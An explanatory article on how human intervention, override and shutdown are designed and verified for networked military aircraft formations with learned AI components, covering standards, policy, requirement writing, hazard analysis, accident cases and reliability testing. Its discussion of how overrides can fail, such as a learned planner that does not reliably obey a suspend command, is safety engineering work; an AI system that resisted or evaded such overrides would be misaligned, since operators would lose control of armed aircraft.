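# Technical controllability of networked mission systems with AI components, and how it is verified

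## What technical controllability means in a networked mission system

A networked mission system connects crewed aircraft, uncrewed aircraft, ground stations and software over a shared data network to carry out a military mission. Such a system is technically controllable if authorised people can predictably intervene in, override or shut down its automated functions. Intervention is the broadest term and covers any operator action that changes what an automated function is doing, from vetoing a proposed route to stopping the function altogether. An override replaces the function's decision with the operator's. A shutdown ends the function but leaves the aircraft in a defined state, since an aircraft in flight cannot simply be switched off.

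Air forces want these systems because uncrewed aircraft can fly into danger ahead of the pilot and software can sift more data than a crew can. These same features put distance, delay and machine judgement between a person and the aircraft they are responsible for. Controllability is the engineering side of that problem. A developer has to build it into the system and then demonstrate it to an authority that can reject the demonstration.

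### The aircraft, the software and the people

In a hypothetical formation, one crewed fighter leads four uncrewed aircraft, numbered One to Four. The pilot directs the group. An operator at a ground station launches and recovers the uncrewed aircraft and can take over any of them from the pilot. A mission commander, also on the ground, has set the area they may enter and the targets they may approach, and engineers loaded those limits into the software before take-off. The network carries positions, sensor data and commands among the aircraft and the people on the ground, and a command from the fighter to Three may have to pass through Two.

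Each uncrewed aircraft carries learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience rather than from hand-written rules. The perception component turns radar and camera data into labelled objects. The planning component assigns tasks and routes, and the manoeuvre component turns the route into movements of the control surfaces. The rest of the aircraft's software is ordinary hand-written code.

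Suppose the perception software on Three labels a civilian radar mast as an air-defence radar. The planner routes Two and Three around it, across a line the commander told everyone to stay behind, and the manoeuvre software flies the new route smoothly. No part has broken, but the pilot could still reject the label, veto the route, steer Three by hand or order both aircraft home. Each of these acts on a different function, and a pilot who can do one may be unable to do another.

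A claim that a system is controllable has to name the function being controlled. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) separate at least four functions of autonomous weapons (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and note that each can have its own degree of automation. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, while people choose the target. A sentry gun with motion detectors targets automatically, and people control everything else.

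Controllability also depends on the person's role. A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for them to act, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. With several aircraft, the person may direct only the group. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines an intelligent robotic swarm as a network of uninhabited vehicles that coordinate among themselves, with some human direction at the level of the mission. The pilot in the example might tell the four aircraft to search an area without choosing where each one goes.

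### Where the phrase comes from

The term "technical controllability" is used in a German discussion about the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European programme to replace existing combat aircraft from 2040. *Future Combat Air System*, an account by the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, describes plans for a new crewed fighter, uncrewed "remote carriers" that fly with it, and an "Air Combat Cloud" that supplies information to all participants in real time. A Fraunhofer institute and Airbus Defence and Space started a working group on responsibility for technology (*Arbeitsgemeinschaft Technikverantwortung*), which first met in September 2019 and included ministries, the armed forces, universities, political foundations and think tanks. The group aimed for "ethical and legal compliance by design", which required it to define the principles first and then find ways to build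 them into the technology.

Fraunhofer holds that digital technology in defence must ensure both technical controllability and responsible use, and treats responsibility as a more fundamental principle than keeping a human in or on the loop. On this view, automation can be the responsible choice where people react too slowly or there is too much data for them to handle. People then exercise responsibility earlier, when they decide to use the system and configure it, but they must still be able to judge whether the rules they gave it fit the case at hand. Fraunhofer doesn't formally define either term, but it is clear enough that technical controllability concerns what the machinery permits, while responsible use concerns what people do with it, including before take-off.

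A system can be technically controllable even when its operator exercises little judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that this is true of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike, however much control the button gives. Whether controllability is enough for responsible use is a matter for the assessment of the whole case, but an engineer can test the machinery without settling that ethical question.

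In June 2026, Germany and France abandoned their joint development of the fighter at the centre of the programme (Singsit, 2026, *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*). The network may still go ahead, as a German government official cited in Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* said the combat cloud would continue as a "European system of systems". This statement expresses one partner's intent and does not specify which aircraft the cloud will connect.

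Fraunhofer's *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)* describes a successor research area that builds on the earlier work but is no longer tied to any one fighter. It concentrates on technical controllability, human-machine interaction and the integration of AI into complex mission systems. Fraunhofer calls for designs that guarantee effective human control "at all times". This is a reasonable development goal, but it is nearly untestable as a requirement because no radio link works at all times. Engineers need a narrower requirement that they can verify.

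### A vocabulary for control

The International Organization for Standardization supplies some. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification usually known by its number, TS 8200, addresses any organisation that builds or uses AI. It treats controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the functioning of an AI system, and it gives two conditions for achieving it. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. (Control theory has a separate, mathematical meaning of the word, which concerns the states that a system's inputs can drive it to; it belongs with proofs from a model.)

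The table applies the main terms to one aircraft of the invented formation.

| Term | ISO's meaning, in brief | Aircraft Three (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorised human or other external agent that performs a control | The pilot, or the ground operator after a handover |
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply control | The command receiver; the function that accepts a new route; the weapon-arming switch |
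| Span of control | The subset of control points that serves a specific purpose | For "go home": the receiver, the route function and the flight-mode selector |
| Engagement of control | A controller takes over a set of control points | The ground operator takes the route function and flight-mode selector, and Three transmits a confirmation |
| Disengagement of control | A controller releases a set of control points | The pilot gives up the same two |
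| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | Circling in cleared airspace, weapons unarmed, link working, fuel for the flight home |
| Cost of control | Resources spent on a control, plus its outside effects | The pilot's attention, extra fuel, a gap in the group's radar coverage |

The definition of "safe state" is stricter than it looks. The circling aircraft meets it only while fuel remains, because a state that leads to a crash is already unsafe. ISO also counts every uncertain state as unsafe, so if neither the pilot nor the ground operator can tell what Three is doing, Three is in an unsafe state even if it is flying exactly as planned. Safety is also separate from correct operation. An aircraft that refuses a valid order and keeps circling has failed to operate as specified, but it may do no harm. One that follows its assigned route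 into the path of a friendly aircraft is unsafe even though it is operating as specified.

A transfer of control is a change from one controller to another, made up of engagement and disengagement. It hands over control points but does not itself apply any control. Suppose the pilot releases Three and the confirmation of the ground operator's takeover gets lost on the network. For some seconds, the pilot believes the operator has the aircraft, but the operator is not sure. Three keeps flying under its own planner the whole time, and its flight would look normal to anyone watching.

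ISO considers control effective only if the controller uses the correct span of control, the control works as intended and the side effects are acceptable, so delivering a command is not enough. Some side effects are permanent. Software that fails to reach the requested state can often return to its earlier state and try again, but a weapon cannot be returned to the aircraft after release.

ISO defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system can neither receive nor execute feasible instructions, and lists an interruption of communication among the causes. On a strict reading, Three becomes unsafe the moment jamming cuts its only link, even if it then flies a pre-programmed route home without a fault, though few aircraft designers would describe it that way. ISO allows the controller to be an external agent other than a human, so a separate monitoring program on board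 could hold the control points while the link is down. This would satisfy ISO but not the definition of technical controllability used for mission systems, which requires that *authorised people* can intervene, and predictably. Anyone who relies on an on-board monitor to claim controllability should therefore state that people could not intervene while the link was down.

### The other meaning, from road vehicles

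Engineers from the car industry use a different definition of controllability. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver" (quoted in Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). For a hazardous event, such as a sudden loss of power steering, an analyst estimates how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation arises and how likely the driver is to avert the harm. The last estimate is controllability, rated in four classes from C0, the easiest to control, to C3, "difficult or uncontrollable".

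TS 8200 describes an interface, while ISO 26262 rates an event in which a person has to act. A stop command that works every time makes an aircraft controllable in the TS 8200 sense, even if no pilot could press the button soon enough. Under ISO 26262, the pilot's slowness would push the rating towards C3. A mission system needs both a working button and a person who can press it in time. A supplier who reports only on the button leaves out the person's ability to respond, which more often depends on luck and workload.

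The road-vehicle definition fails when there is no driver. Shinde and colleagues propose to fill the gap with "transferability": the ability of the vehicle to move safely from its main driving software to a fallback, within the time before a fault becomes dangerous. They grade it from T0, a seamless and fully redundant transition, to T3, no usable fallback. They then separate what the designers claim from what the evidence supports:

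ΔT(o, s, f) = T_achievable(o, s, f) − T_designed(f)

Here f is the kind of fault, o the operating conditions and s the scene at the moment of the fault. A positive gap means that the evidence falls short of the claim. Suppose, again with invented grades, that the designers claim T1 for Three's return home after a planner failure, but the tests support only T2 when satellite navigation is jammed. The gap is then +1, and the developer must qualify the claim, test further or restrict the aircraft to conditions where the gap closes. If the gap is two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions until the design or the limits of use change.

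Shinde and colleagues offer this as a supplement for standards bodies to consider, and they warn that the thresholds between grades need calibrating for each type of vehicle. The idea still applies well to aircraft, because a fallback shown on the architecture diagram may not work in that day's weather.

### What official texts demand

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed of the official texts. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must end the engagement or obtain further operator input. The operator's interface must be easy to understand, give feedback on system status and provide clear procedures for trained operators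 to activate and deactivate functions. The directive also incorporates the department's AI ethics principles. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

Much of this resembles technical controllability, but the directive contains no general duty to fit an override. Brookings reproduces a definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Systems with an operator override are only one kind. Firlej and Taeihagh, writing about the 2012 edition, explain that the US government deliberately chose "judgment" over "control" because it found "control" too restrictive, since the word could suggest a tool that needs constant human input. They distinguish direct control, such as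 an operator's power to override, from indirect control, which is the trust that design and testing can justify. The directive relies on both, and its clearest example of direct control is the duty to terminate or ask the operator.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, which leaves a gap in its coverage of networks. If Four carried only sensors, it would fall outside the rules when considered by itself, even though its data might send Three towards a target.

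The directive is also under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and late that month Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean newspaper report relaying the Washington Post, described the new version as still unpublished. As of early December 2026 no revised text appears to be public, so developers have only the 2023 wording, which may change.

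The memorandum requires national-security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is very close to ISO's two conditions, one for observing the system and one for acting on it. The White House also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's ability to shut down its own planning software remotely, even if well intended, would then count against the aircraft under this requirement.

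NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a governability principle worded almost the same as the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence has no principle of that name. Its directive on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936, sets out how project teams should apply the ministry's own ethics principles, one of which calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Coalition partners on a shared network therefore work under differently worded principles. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, lists three policy formulations in use among Australia's partners. A requirement that cites only one of them may mean little to another country's operators.

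It is uncertain how far projects meet such demands, and the little evidence available is discouraging. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although monitoring is half of the White House's definition of controllability. The sample is too small to represent all the Pentagon's AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

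International requirements for controllability may be weakening. Segye Ilbo, citing the Post's anonymous sources, reports that US and Russian diplomats at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 removed two requirements from a non-binding draft. One was that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, and the other was that a human review AI-selected targets before an attack.

American targeting doctrine points the same way, according to Bloomberg News, which reviewed a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps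 commanders responsible for events in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the new chapter if the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. Bloomberg's reading is hard to check because the document is not public.

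Having the AI initiate actions while a human monitors, instead of having the human initiate each one, would greatly change controllability. When a human initiates each action, a distracted pilot or a dead radio link prevents it. When the AI initiates, the action goes ahead despite either failure, unless the designers have made it wait for fresh permission. The override, previously a second line of defence, becomes the main one, and it works only if the operator notices the problem, decides and gets a command through before the effect becomes permanent.

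### Why learned components and networks make it harder to show

One of ISO's conditions is that a system must represent its states to the controller. Engineers can at least list the modes of conventional flight software (taxi, climb, follow route, circle, return, land), but no such list exists for a learned component. ISO concedes that nobody can fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. The display in the fighter may correctly show that Three is in "follow route" while Three's perception software is in a state that nobody has named or tested and that has no symbol on the display.

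This also weakens the word "predictably". Suppose the pilot orders Three to turn back. The manoeuvre software may have made the turn cleanly in ten thousand simulated flights, but those successes are poor evidence of what it will do under a combination of speed, damage and sensor error that was absent from its training. Retraining brings the problem back, because a new version of the software can respond differently to the same order. Demonstrating controllability takes the most effort in systems whose underlying technique cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. ISO notes that controllability can be important for these systems, and considers it important at every level of automation.

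Networking makes the other condition, that the system accept and execute instructions, harder to meet. A jammed or broken link is the obvious threat, but delay is always present. If the position on the pilot's display is two seconds old and a command takes two more seconds to arrive and take effect (invented figures), then Three, flying at 250 metres per second, will be a kilometre from where the pilot saw it. Three will have executed the command, but the command may no longer be the right one.

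A network also multiplies the situations a test team has to consider. If each uncrewed aircraft has six flight modes, a link that is up or down, and three possibilities for who holds its control points (the pilot, the ground operator or nobody), there are 36 combinations for one aircraft and 36⁴, or 1,679,616, for four. Many are equivalent, and good analysis can group them, but the count still leaves out everything the learned components might perceive.

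The aircraft also affect one another. If the pilot sends Three home, the planner may move Two and Four to cover the gap, and one of them may then cross the line the pilot was trying to protect. A test of Three alone would show a successful override, and tests of Two and Four alone would not reveal the fault, because it lies in how the group responds to losing a member. Passing separate tests of all four aircraft therefore does not prove that the formation is controllable.

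## Writing intervention requirements that can be tested

The requirement "The pilot shall be able to intervene in the uncrewed aircraft" is too vague to show whether a system meets it, because it gives no response time, number of aircraft or operating conditions. A developer could claim to have met it after one pilot turned one aircraft round on a clear day. An authority could reject the same system because an aircraft took a minute to respond under jamming. Both would have read the requirement correctly.

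Governments have the same difficulty with general policies on human control. Firlej and Taeihagh describe how officials turn such a policy into specific rules about what people must do and how. The policy stays general because it has to fit changing circumstances and some matters are too technical for the people who write it. In a mission system, the engineer who writes the requirements has to make the policy specific.

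### What the sentence has to contain

A tester needs eight details. The table gives them for the requirement that the pilot of the invented formation must be able to suspend the task of all four uncrewed aircraft.

| Detail | Invented example | What could pass as a success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervenes | The pilot of the crewed fighter | An engineer at a desk stops the aircraft |
| Function | The assigned task of all four uncrewed aircraft | One aircraft stops |
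| Starting states | Any flight mode except take-off and landing | Every test starts from level flight |
| Control point | The suspend switch on the throttle | The pilot finds the command three menus down |
| Time | 10 seconds from the moment the data that reveal the problem reach the fighter | The aircraft stop eventually |
| End state | Task stopped, weapon release blocked, aircraft turning into a cleared holding circle | The aircraft acknowledge the command |
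| Probability | At least 0.99 | It works once |
| Conditions | The weather, workload and link quality listed in the test plan | It works on a calm day |

The full requirement is as follows. From any flight mode except take-off and landing, the pilot shall be able to suspend the task of all four uncrewed aircraft with the switch on the throttle. Within 10 seconds after the revealing data reach the fighter, all four shall have stopped their task, blocked weapon release and begun turning into a cleared holding circle. This shall happen with a probability of at least 0.99 under the conditions in the test plan.

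The end state is the easiest detail to get wrong. Under ISO's TS 8200, designers should identify the target states during development and verify the transitions into them during system testing. It recommends that a state last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe it and that a defined set of operations leads into it. "Under control" is useless as an end state by these criteria. A holding circle is much better because it lasts for minutes and shows up on a tracking radar.

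Reaching the circle takes time, though. ISO splits a transition into launching, when the system starts the necessary internal operations, and adaptation, when it adjusts until it settles in the new state. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second in a level 2 g turn takes about 90 seconds to fly a full circle, so no design could complete the manoeuvre in 10 seconds. The requirement therefore sets a deadline for starting the turn, and a separate requirement should limit where the aircraft flies afterwards.

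ISO also distinguishes a sufficient condition, which causes a transition by itself, from a necessary one, which only permits it. The suspend switch should be a sufficient condition. If Three circles only when its planning software also rates circling as worthwhile, the pilot can request circling but cannot override the software.

### Which intervention to require

Suspending is one of several interventions the engineer could have chosen. They differ in how much the pilot has to know and how much of the aircraft's software has to work.

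| Intervention | What happens | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The pilot rejects a proposed action before it starts | There is nothing to undo | The software has to wait for an answer |
| Redirect | The pilot gives a new task or route | The aircraft stays useful | The pilot needs a better plan, and the planner that caused the problem may have to carry it out |
| Suspend | The aircraft stops its task and circles | The pilot only has to see that something is wrong, and can reverse the decision | Circling uses fuel and may block other traffic |
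| Take over | A person steers | It can handle cases the software cannot | It needs a good link, a current picture and one person's full attention |
| Return | The aircraft flies home on a prepared route | It needs no further orders | The group loses a member, and the route may no longer be clear |
| Terminate | The aircraft ends its flight in a chosen area | It can stop an aircraft that responds to nothing else | It destroys the aircraft and may endanger people below |

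Some decisions can come earlier than any of these. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control gives people more time to think but less accurate information about the situation than real-time control does. The researchers recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. In the invented formation, the commander's line is prior control, and the suspend switch provides real-time control in cases the commander did not foresee.

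Taking over gives the pilot the most authority but is a poor choice for a group of four uncrewed aircraft. A pilot who has to fly the fighter could steer at most one of them by hand, while the other three would carry on with the task. Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn against giving a person a decision without enough time or information to make it. Their example is a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands the driver a difficult traffic situation, and the driver then takes the blame for a design fault.

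Suspending suits a problem that affects the whole group, but a stationary or circling vehicle isn't automatically safe. In August 2024, a 16-foot uncrewed research vessel was holding its position in "hold mode" on Lake Erie, on a route that larger pleasure boats use. A 45-foot boat hit it at about 20 knots (The Maritime Executive, *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*), and the boat's operator suffered minor injuries. The vessel's remote pilot was working from home and its navigation cameras were off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that nobody had monitored the vessel adequately in that mode and that it was a hazard to navigation. In October 2026, the board called for new rules for uncrewed vessels (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). For Three, the requirement therefore has to limit circling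 to cleared airspace and name someone who keeps watching.

### Dividing the ten seconds

The 10 seconds form a latency budget, which the engineer divides among five stages. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Limit | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.5 s | The warning appears in the fighter |
| Noticing and deciding | 7 s | The pilot reaches for the switch |
| Input | 1 s | The fighter's computer registers the command |
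| Network | 1 s | The last of the four aircraft has received it |
| Execution | 0.5 s | The last of the four has stopped its task and begun to turn |
| Total | 10 s | |

The operator gets most of the available time. Halving the network delay would save half a second, while a clearer warning might save several. Tests with real operators are needed to determine whether 7 seconds is enough. Jamming can also make the network limit impossible to meet.

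The total time budget must be based on the situation the pilot is trying to prevent. At 250 metres per second, Three covers 2.5 kilometres in 10 seconds. If it is heading straight for the commander's line, a 2 g turn carries it about 3.7 kilometres further before it is flying parallel to the line. The warning must therefore come at least 6.2 kilometres before the line, plus 250 metres for every second of delay in the data. If the designers cannot provide that distance, they can shorten the budget or base the warning on the planned route, which is available before the aircraft gets close.

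Suppose now that each supplier shows that its stage meets its limit 99% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the whole chain meets 10 seconds 99% of the time, but the guarantee is weaker:

P(all five limits met) ≥ 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.95

In 100 suspensions, each of the five stages may miss its limit once. Only one suspension runs late if all five misses happen during it, but up to five may run late if the misses are spread out. Without knowing how the misses are distributed, the engineer can promise only that 95% of suspensions will finish on time. Assuming that the stages fail independently raises this only to about 95.1% (0.99⁵). The real figure may be higher because a quick pilot can make up for a slow network, but the suppliers' separate results don't prove that.

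To guarantee that the whole chain meets its limit with probability 0.99, the stages' chances of missing their own limits must add up to no more than 0.01. The engineer could require each of the five stages to meet its limit with probability 0.998. If people vary more than computers do, it is more realistic to require 0.999 from each of the four technical stages and 0.994 from the pilot.

The guarantee also depends on the number of aircraft, because the network and execution limits apply to the slowest of the four. If the suppliers report 99% for each aircraft separately, there are eleven limits, three shared and two for each aircraft, and the guarantee falls to 89%.

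### Finding the cases in which a command does harm

The requirement so far assumes that suspending the task helps. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding the situations in which a command, or the lack of one, leads to harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts it with older methods that trace accidents back through a chain of failures. STPA also looks for accidents in which every part works as specified, such as the one in which Three, starting from a wrong label, flies smoothly across the commander's line.

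**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they cannot accept, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For the invented formation, three will do:

- H-1: An uncrewed aircraft crosses the commander's line.
- H-2: Two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation.
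- H-3: An uncrewed aircraft has too little fuel to reach a runway.

"Radio failure" doesn't belong on this list because it is a possible cause of all three hazards. "Unsafe flight" doesn't either, because the list is supposed to define "unsafe". Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "no uncrewed aircraft may cross the line".

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down the page and feedback going up. The commander is at the top, followed by the pilot and the ground operator, the planning software, the manoeuvre software and the airframe. Each controller acts on a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. A command arrow means only that the design will include a way to send that command, since a control structure, as Leveson and Thomas write, "does not assume obedience".

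A fault can already be visible in the drawing. If the drawing has an arrow for the suspend command but none for a confirmation, the pilot cannot tell whether Three has stopped. If the pilot and the ground operator can both suspend Three, either can act quickly, but each may assume the other has already done it.

The analyst identifies unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command can lead to a hazard. Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because designers would not include a command that was always harmful.

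| Type | Unsafe control action (invented) | Requirement derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot does not suspend Three while its planned route crosses the commander's line [H-1] | The fighter shall display a warning within 0.5 seconds of receiving a route that crosses the line |
| Given when harmful | The pilot suspends Four while it is in a corridor that other aircraft are using [H-2] | An aircraft suspended outside cleared holding airspace shall fly to the nearest cleared area before it circles |
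| Too early, too late or out of order | The pilot suspends Three too late for it to turn before the line [H-1] | The fighter shall register the pilot's command within 8.5 seconds of receiving the data |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pilot keeps Three suspended until it can no longer reach a runway [H-3] | A suspended aircraft shall fly home when its fuel falls to the amount needed for the flight plus a reserve |

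The main requirement, that every aircraft start turning into a circle within 10 seconds, has to change because of the corridor case. Aircraft Four should instead stop its task within 10 seconds and head for the nearest cleared area. A test team using the original wording would have marked this safer behaviour as a failure.

Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe action into a constraint on its controller. For the missing command, the constraint would be "the pilot must suspend Three when its route crosses the line". This rule belongs in the pilot's training, but a test engineer could measure little of it, so in the table the fighter must give a warning instead. The 8.5 seconds cover the display, the pilot and the switch together, and only tests with pilots can check that figure.

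Errors of duration apply only to continuous commands. Here, the aircraft stay suspended for as long as the switch is on. If the designers instead used separate "suspend" and "resume" commands, the analyst would find the fuel problem by asking what happens when the pilot gives "resume" too late.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why an unsafe action might occur and why an aircraft might fail to carry out a correct one. The pilot may leave Three alone because the display still shows its old route. Or the pilot may suspend Three correctly, but an older route order, delayed on its way through Two, then arrives and restarts the task. The second scenario yields another requirement, that each aircraft shall reject any order issued before the latest suspend command it has accepted. This step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025)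 proposes a more formal process meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations in which an action would be unsafe, such as the corridor. STPA also considers the worst case regardless of its likelihood, and the handbook's sample requirements have "TBD" (to be determined) in place of the number of seconds, so the probabilities and deadlines have to come from elsewhere.

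### Two accidents with drone boats

Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that the US Navy had two accidents that summer while testing autonomous boats off California. In July, one boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat struck its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention.

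A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

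More is public about the towing accident. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), attributes the command to an operator on the dock who mistakenly sent a message that released the lock against autonomous mode. The boat was tied to another object at the time, and autonomous mode required it to stay 80 metres away from all objects.

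If Manson's account is right, this was a command given when it was harmful. Releasing the lock was normal once the boats were well out at sea but dangerous in the harbour. The distance rule was also sensible in open water. An STPA table with the context "while under tow" would have led to the requirement that the boat shall not enter autonomous mode while a tow line is attached. The dock operator's slip was human error, but a design that lets one mistaken message start a boat under tow is also at fault.

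The accident also shows why a requirement has to specify who can intervene. The captain was closest to the danger but had no way to take control of the boat. According to Manson, engineers afterwards added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. These changes make a repeat less likely and easier to notice, but as she describes them, neither lets a captain stop a boat that is already moving.

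The requirement missing in the July collision was probably a group-level one, that when one boat stalls, the others shall stop or keep clear within a stated time. It is not publicly known whether anyone tried to stop the second boat. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels. The accident record is therefore too short to estimate a failure probability from, so developers have to establish it with trials.

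### How many trials a probability costs

The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of trials and accept no failures. If a system succeeds with probability R each time, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. The trials show a reliability of at least R at 95% confidence when

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05

The engineer chooses n so that, if the true reliability were R or lower, all n trials would succeed at most 5% of the time. The smallest such n is ln 0.05 / ln R, rounded up. If all n trials succeed, the engineer accepts the result as evidence that the reliability is above R.

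| Reliability to show | Trials without a failure | True reliability needed for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 0.9982 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 0.99965 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 0.999965 |

The documentation for `reliability`, a software library for such calculations, gives the same figure of 2,995 and warns that a single failure means the test has not shown the target. The right-hand column shows how demanding these tests are for developers. A formation whose true reliability is exactly 0.99 has only a 5% chance of passing 299 trials. To have a 90% chance, a formation must fail no more than about once in 2,800 suspensions.

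A plan can allow failures in exchange for more trials. For a reliability of 0.99 at 95% confidence, allowing one failure raises the number of trials from 299 to 473. The team has to choose the plan before testing starts, because adding trials after a failure until the result passes invalidates the calculation. The team also has to choose the confidence level. ASTM, a standards organisation, lists 99%, 95%, 90% and 63.2% as common values. For a reliability of 0.99 with no failures, these require 459, 299, 230 and 100 trials. If a supplier reports "0.99 demonstrated" without the confidence level, the number of trials behind the claim could vary by a factor of more than four.

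All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. JMP, a maker of statistical software, bases its version of the calculation on "n independent units". If one pilot presses the switch 299 times in an afternoon, with the same software and in the same weather, the trials are not independent, because the same problem could affect all of them and the pilot soon expects the warning. Each press of the switch counts as one trial, even with four aircraft, because the requirement covers the whole group. The trial fails if any of the four is late.

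The trials must also represent the conditions in the requirement. Suppose all 299 trials succeed and 30 of them take place under jamming. The result supports 0.99 for that mixture of conditions, but the 30 jammed trials alone support only about 0.90. If jamming is more common in combat than in the test plan, the 0.99 figure no longer applies. Claiming 0.99 under jamming requires 299 jammed trials without a failure.

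The choice of R should depend first on the consequences of failure and then on the testing time required. If a fleet suspends its aircraft 1,000 times a year, a reliability of 0.99 permits ten failures a year, and 0.999 permits one. Ten may be tolerable if a failure means a wasted patrol, but not if it means an attack on the wrong target. At ten minutes of flying per trial, with five aircraft in the air each time, the 299 trials for 0.99 take about 50 hours, and the 2,995 trials for 0.999 take about 500.

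Regulators have asked for a reliability of 0.999 where a failure could be catastrophic. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set that figure, with 95% confidence, for flight termination systems, which end the flight of a rocket that has gone astray. It required developers to demonstrate the predicted reliability by analysis, including a search for single points of failure, and did not require 2,995 launches. The figure applied to equipment, whereas the 10-second requirement also depends on a pilot noticing something.

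If the stages are tested separately, a computer can repeat the network tests, but each stage needs many trials. Under the earlier split, each technical stage must achieve 0.999 and the pilot 0.994. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials for each technical stage and 498 for the pilot. However, each of the five results then has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all five are right may be as low as 75%. Raising it to 95% takes 99% confidence in each result, which requires 4,603 trials for each technical stage and 766 for the pilot.

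Testing the complete chain, including the pilot, still takes only 299 trials to support the same overall claim. Separate tests are better for finding out which stage is slow, and engineers can run many of them before the first flight. But engineers need fewer trials to test the requirement itself if they press the switch and time all four aircraft.

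## Building an override that does not rely on the learned component

A suspend switch is of little use if it works only through the software the pilot is trying to stop. Suppose the designers of the invented formation feed the switch's signal into Three's planner as an input alongside the map and sensor data, and train the planner to circle whenever that input is on. Three may circle in every test, but like any trained response, this one could fail under an unusual mix of inputs, which is when the pilot is most likely to press the switch.

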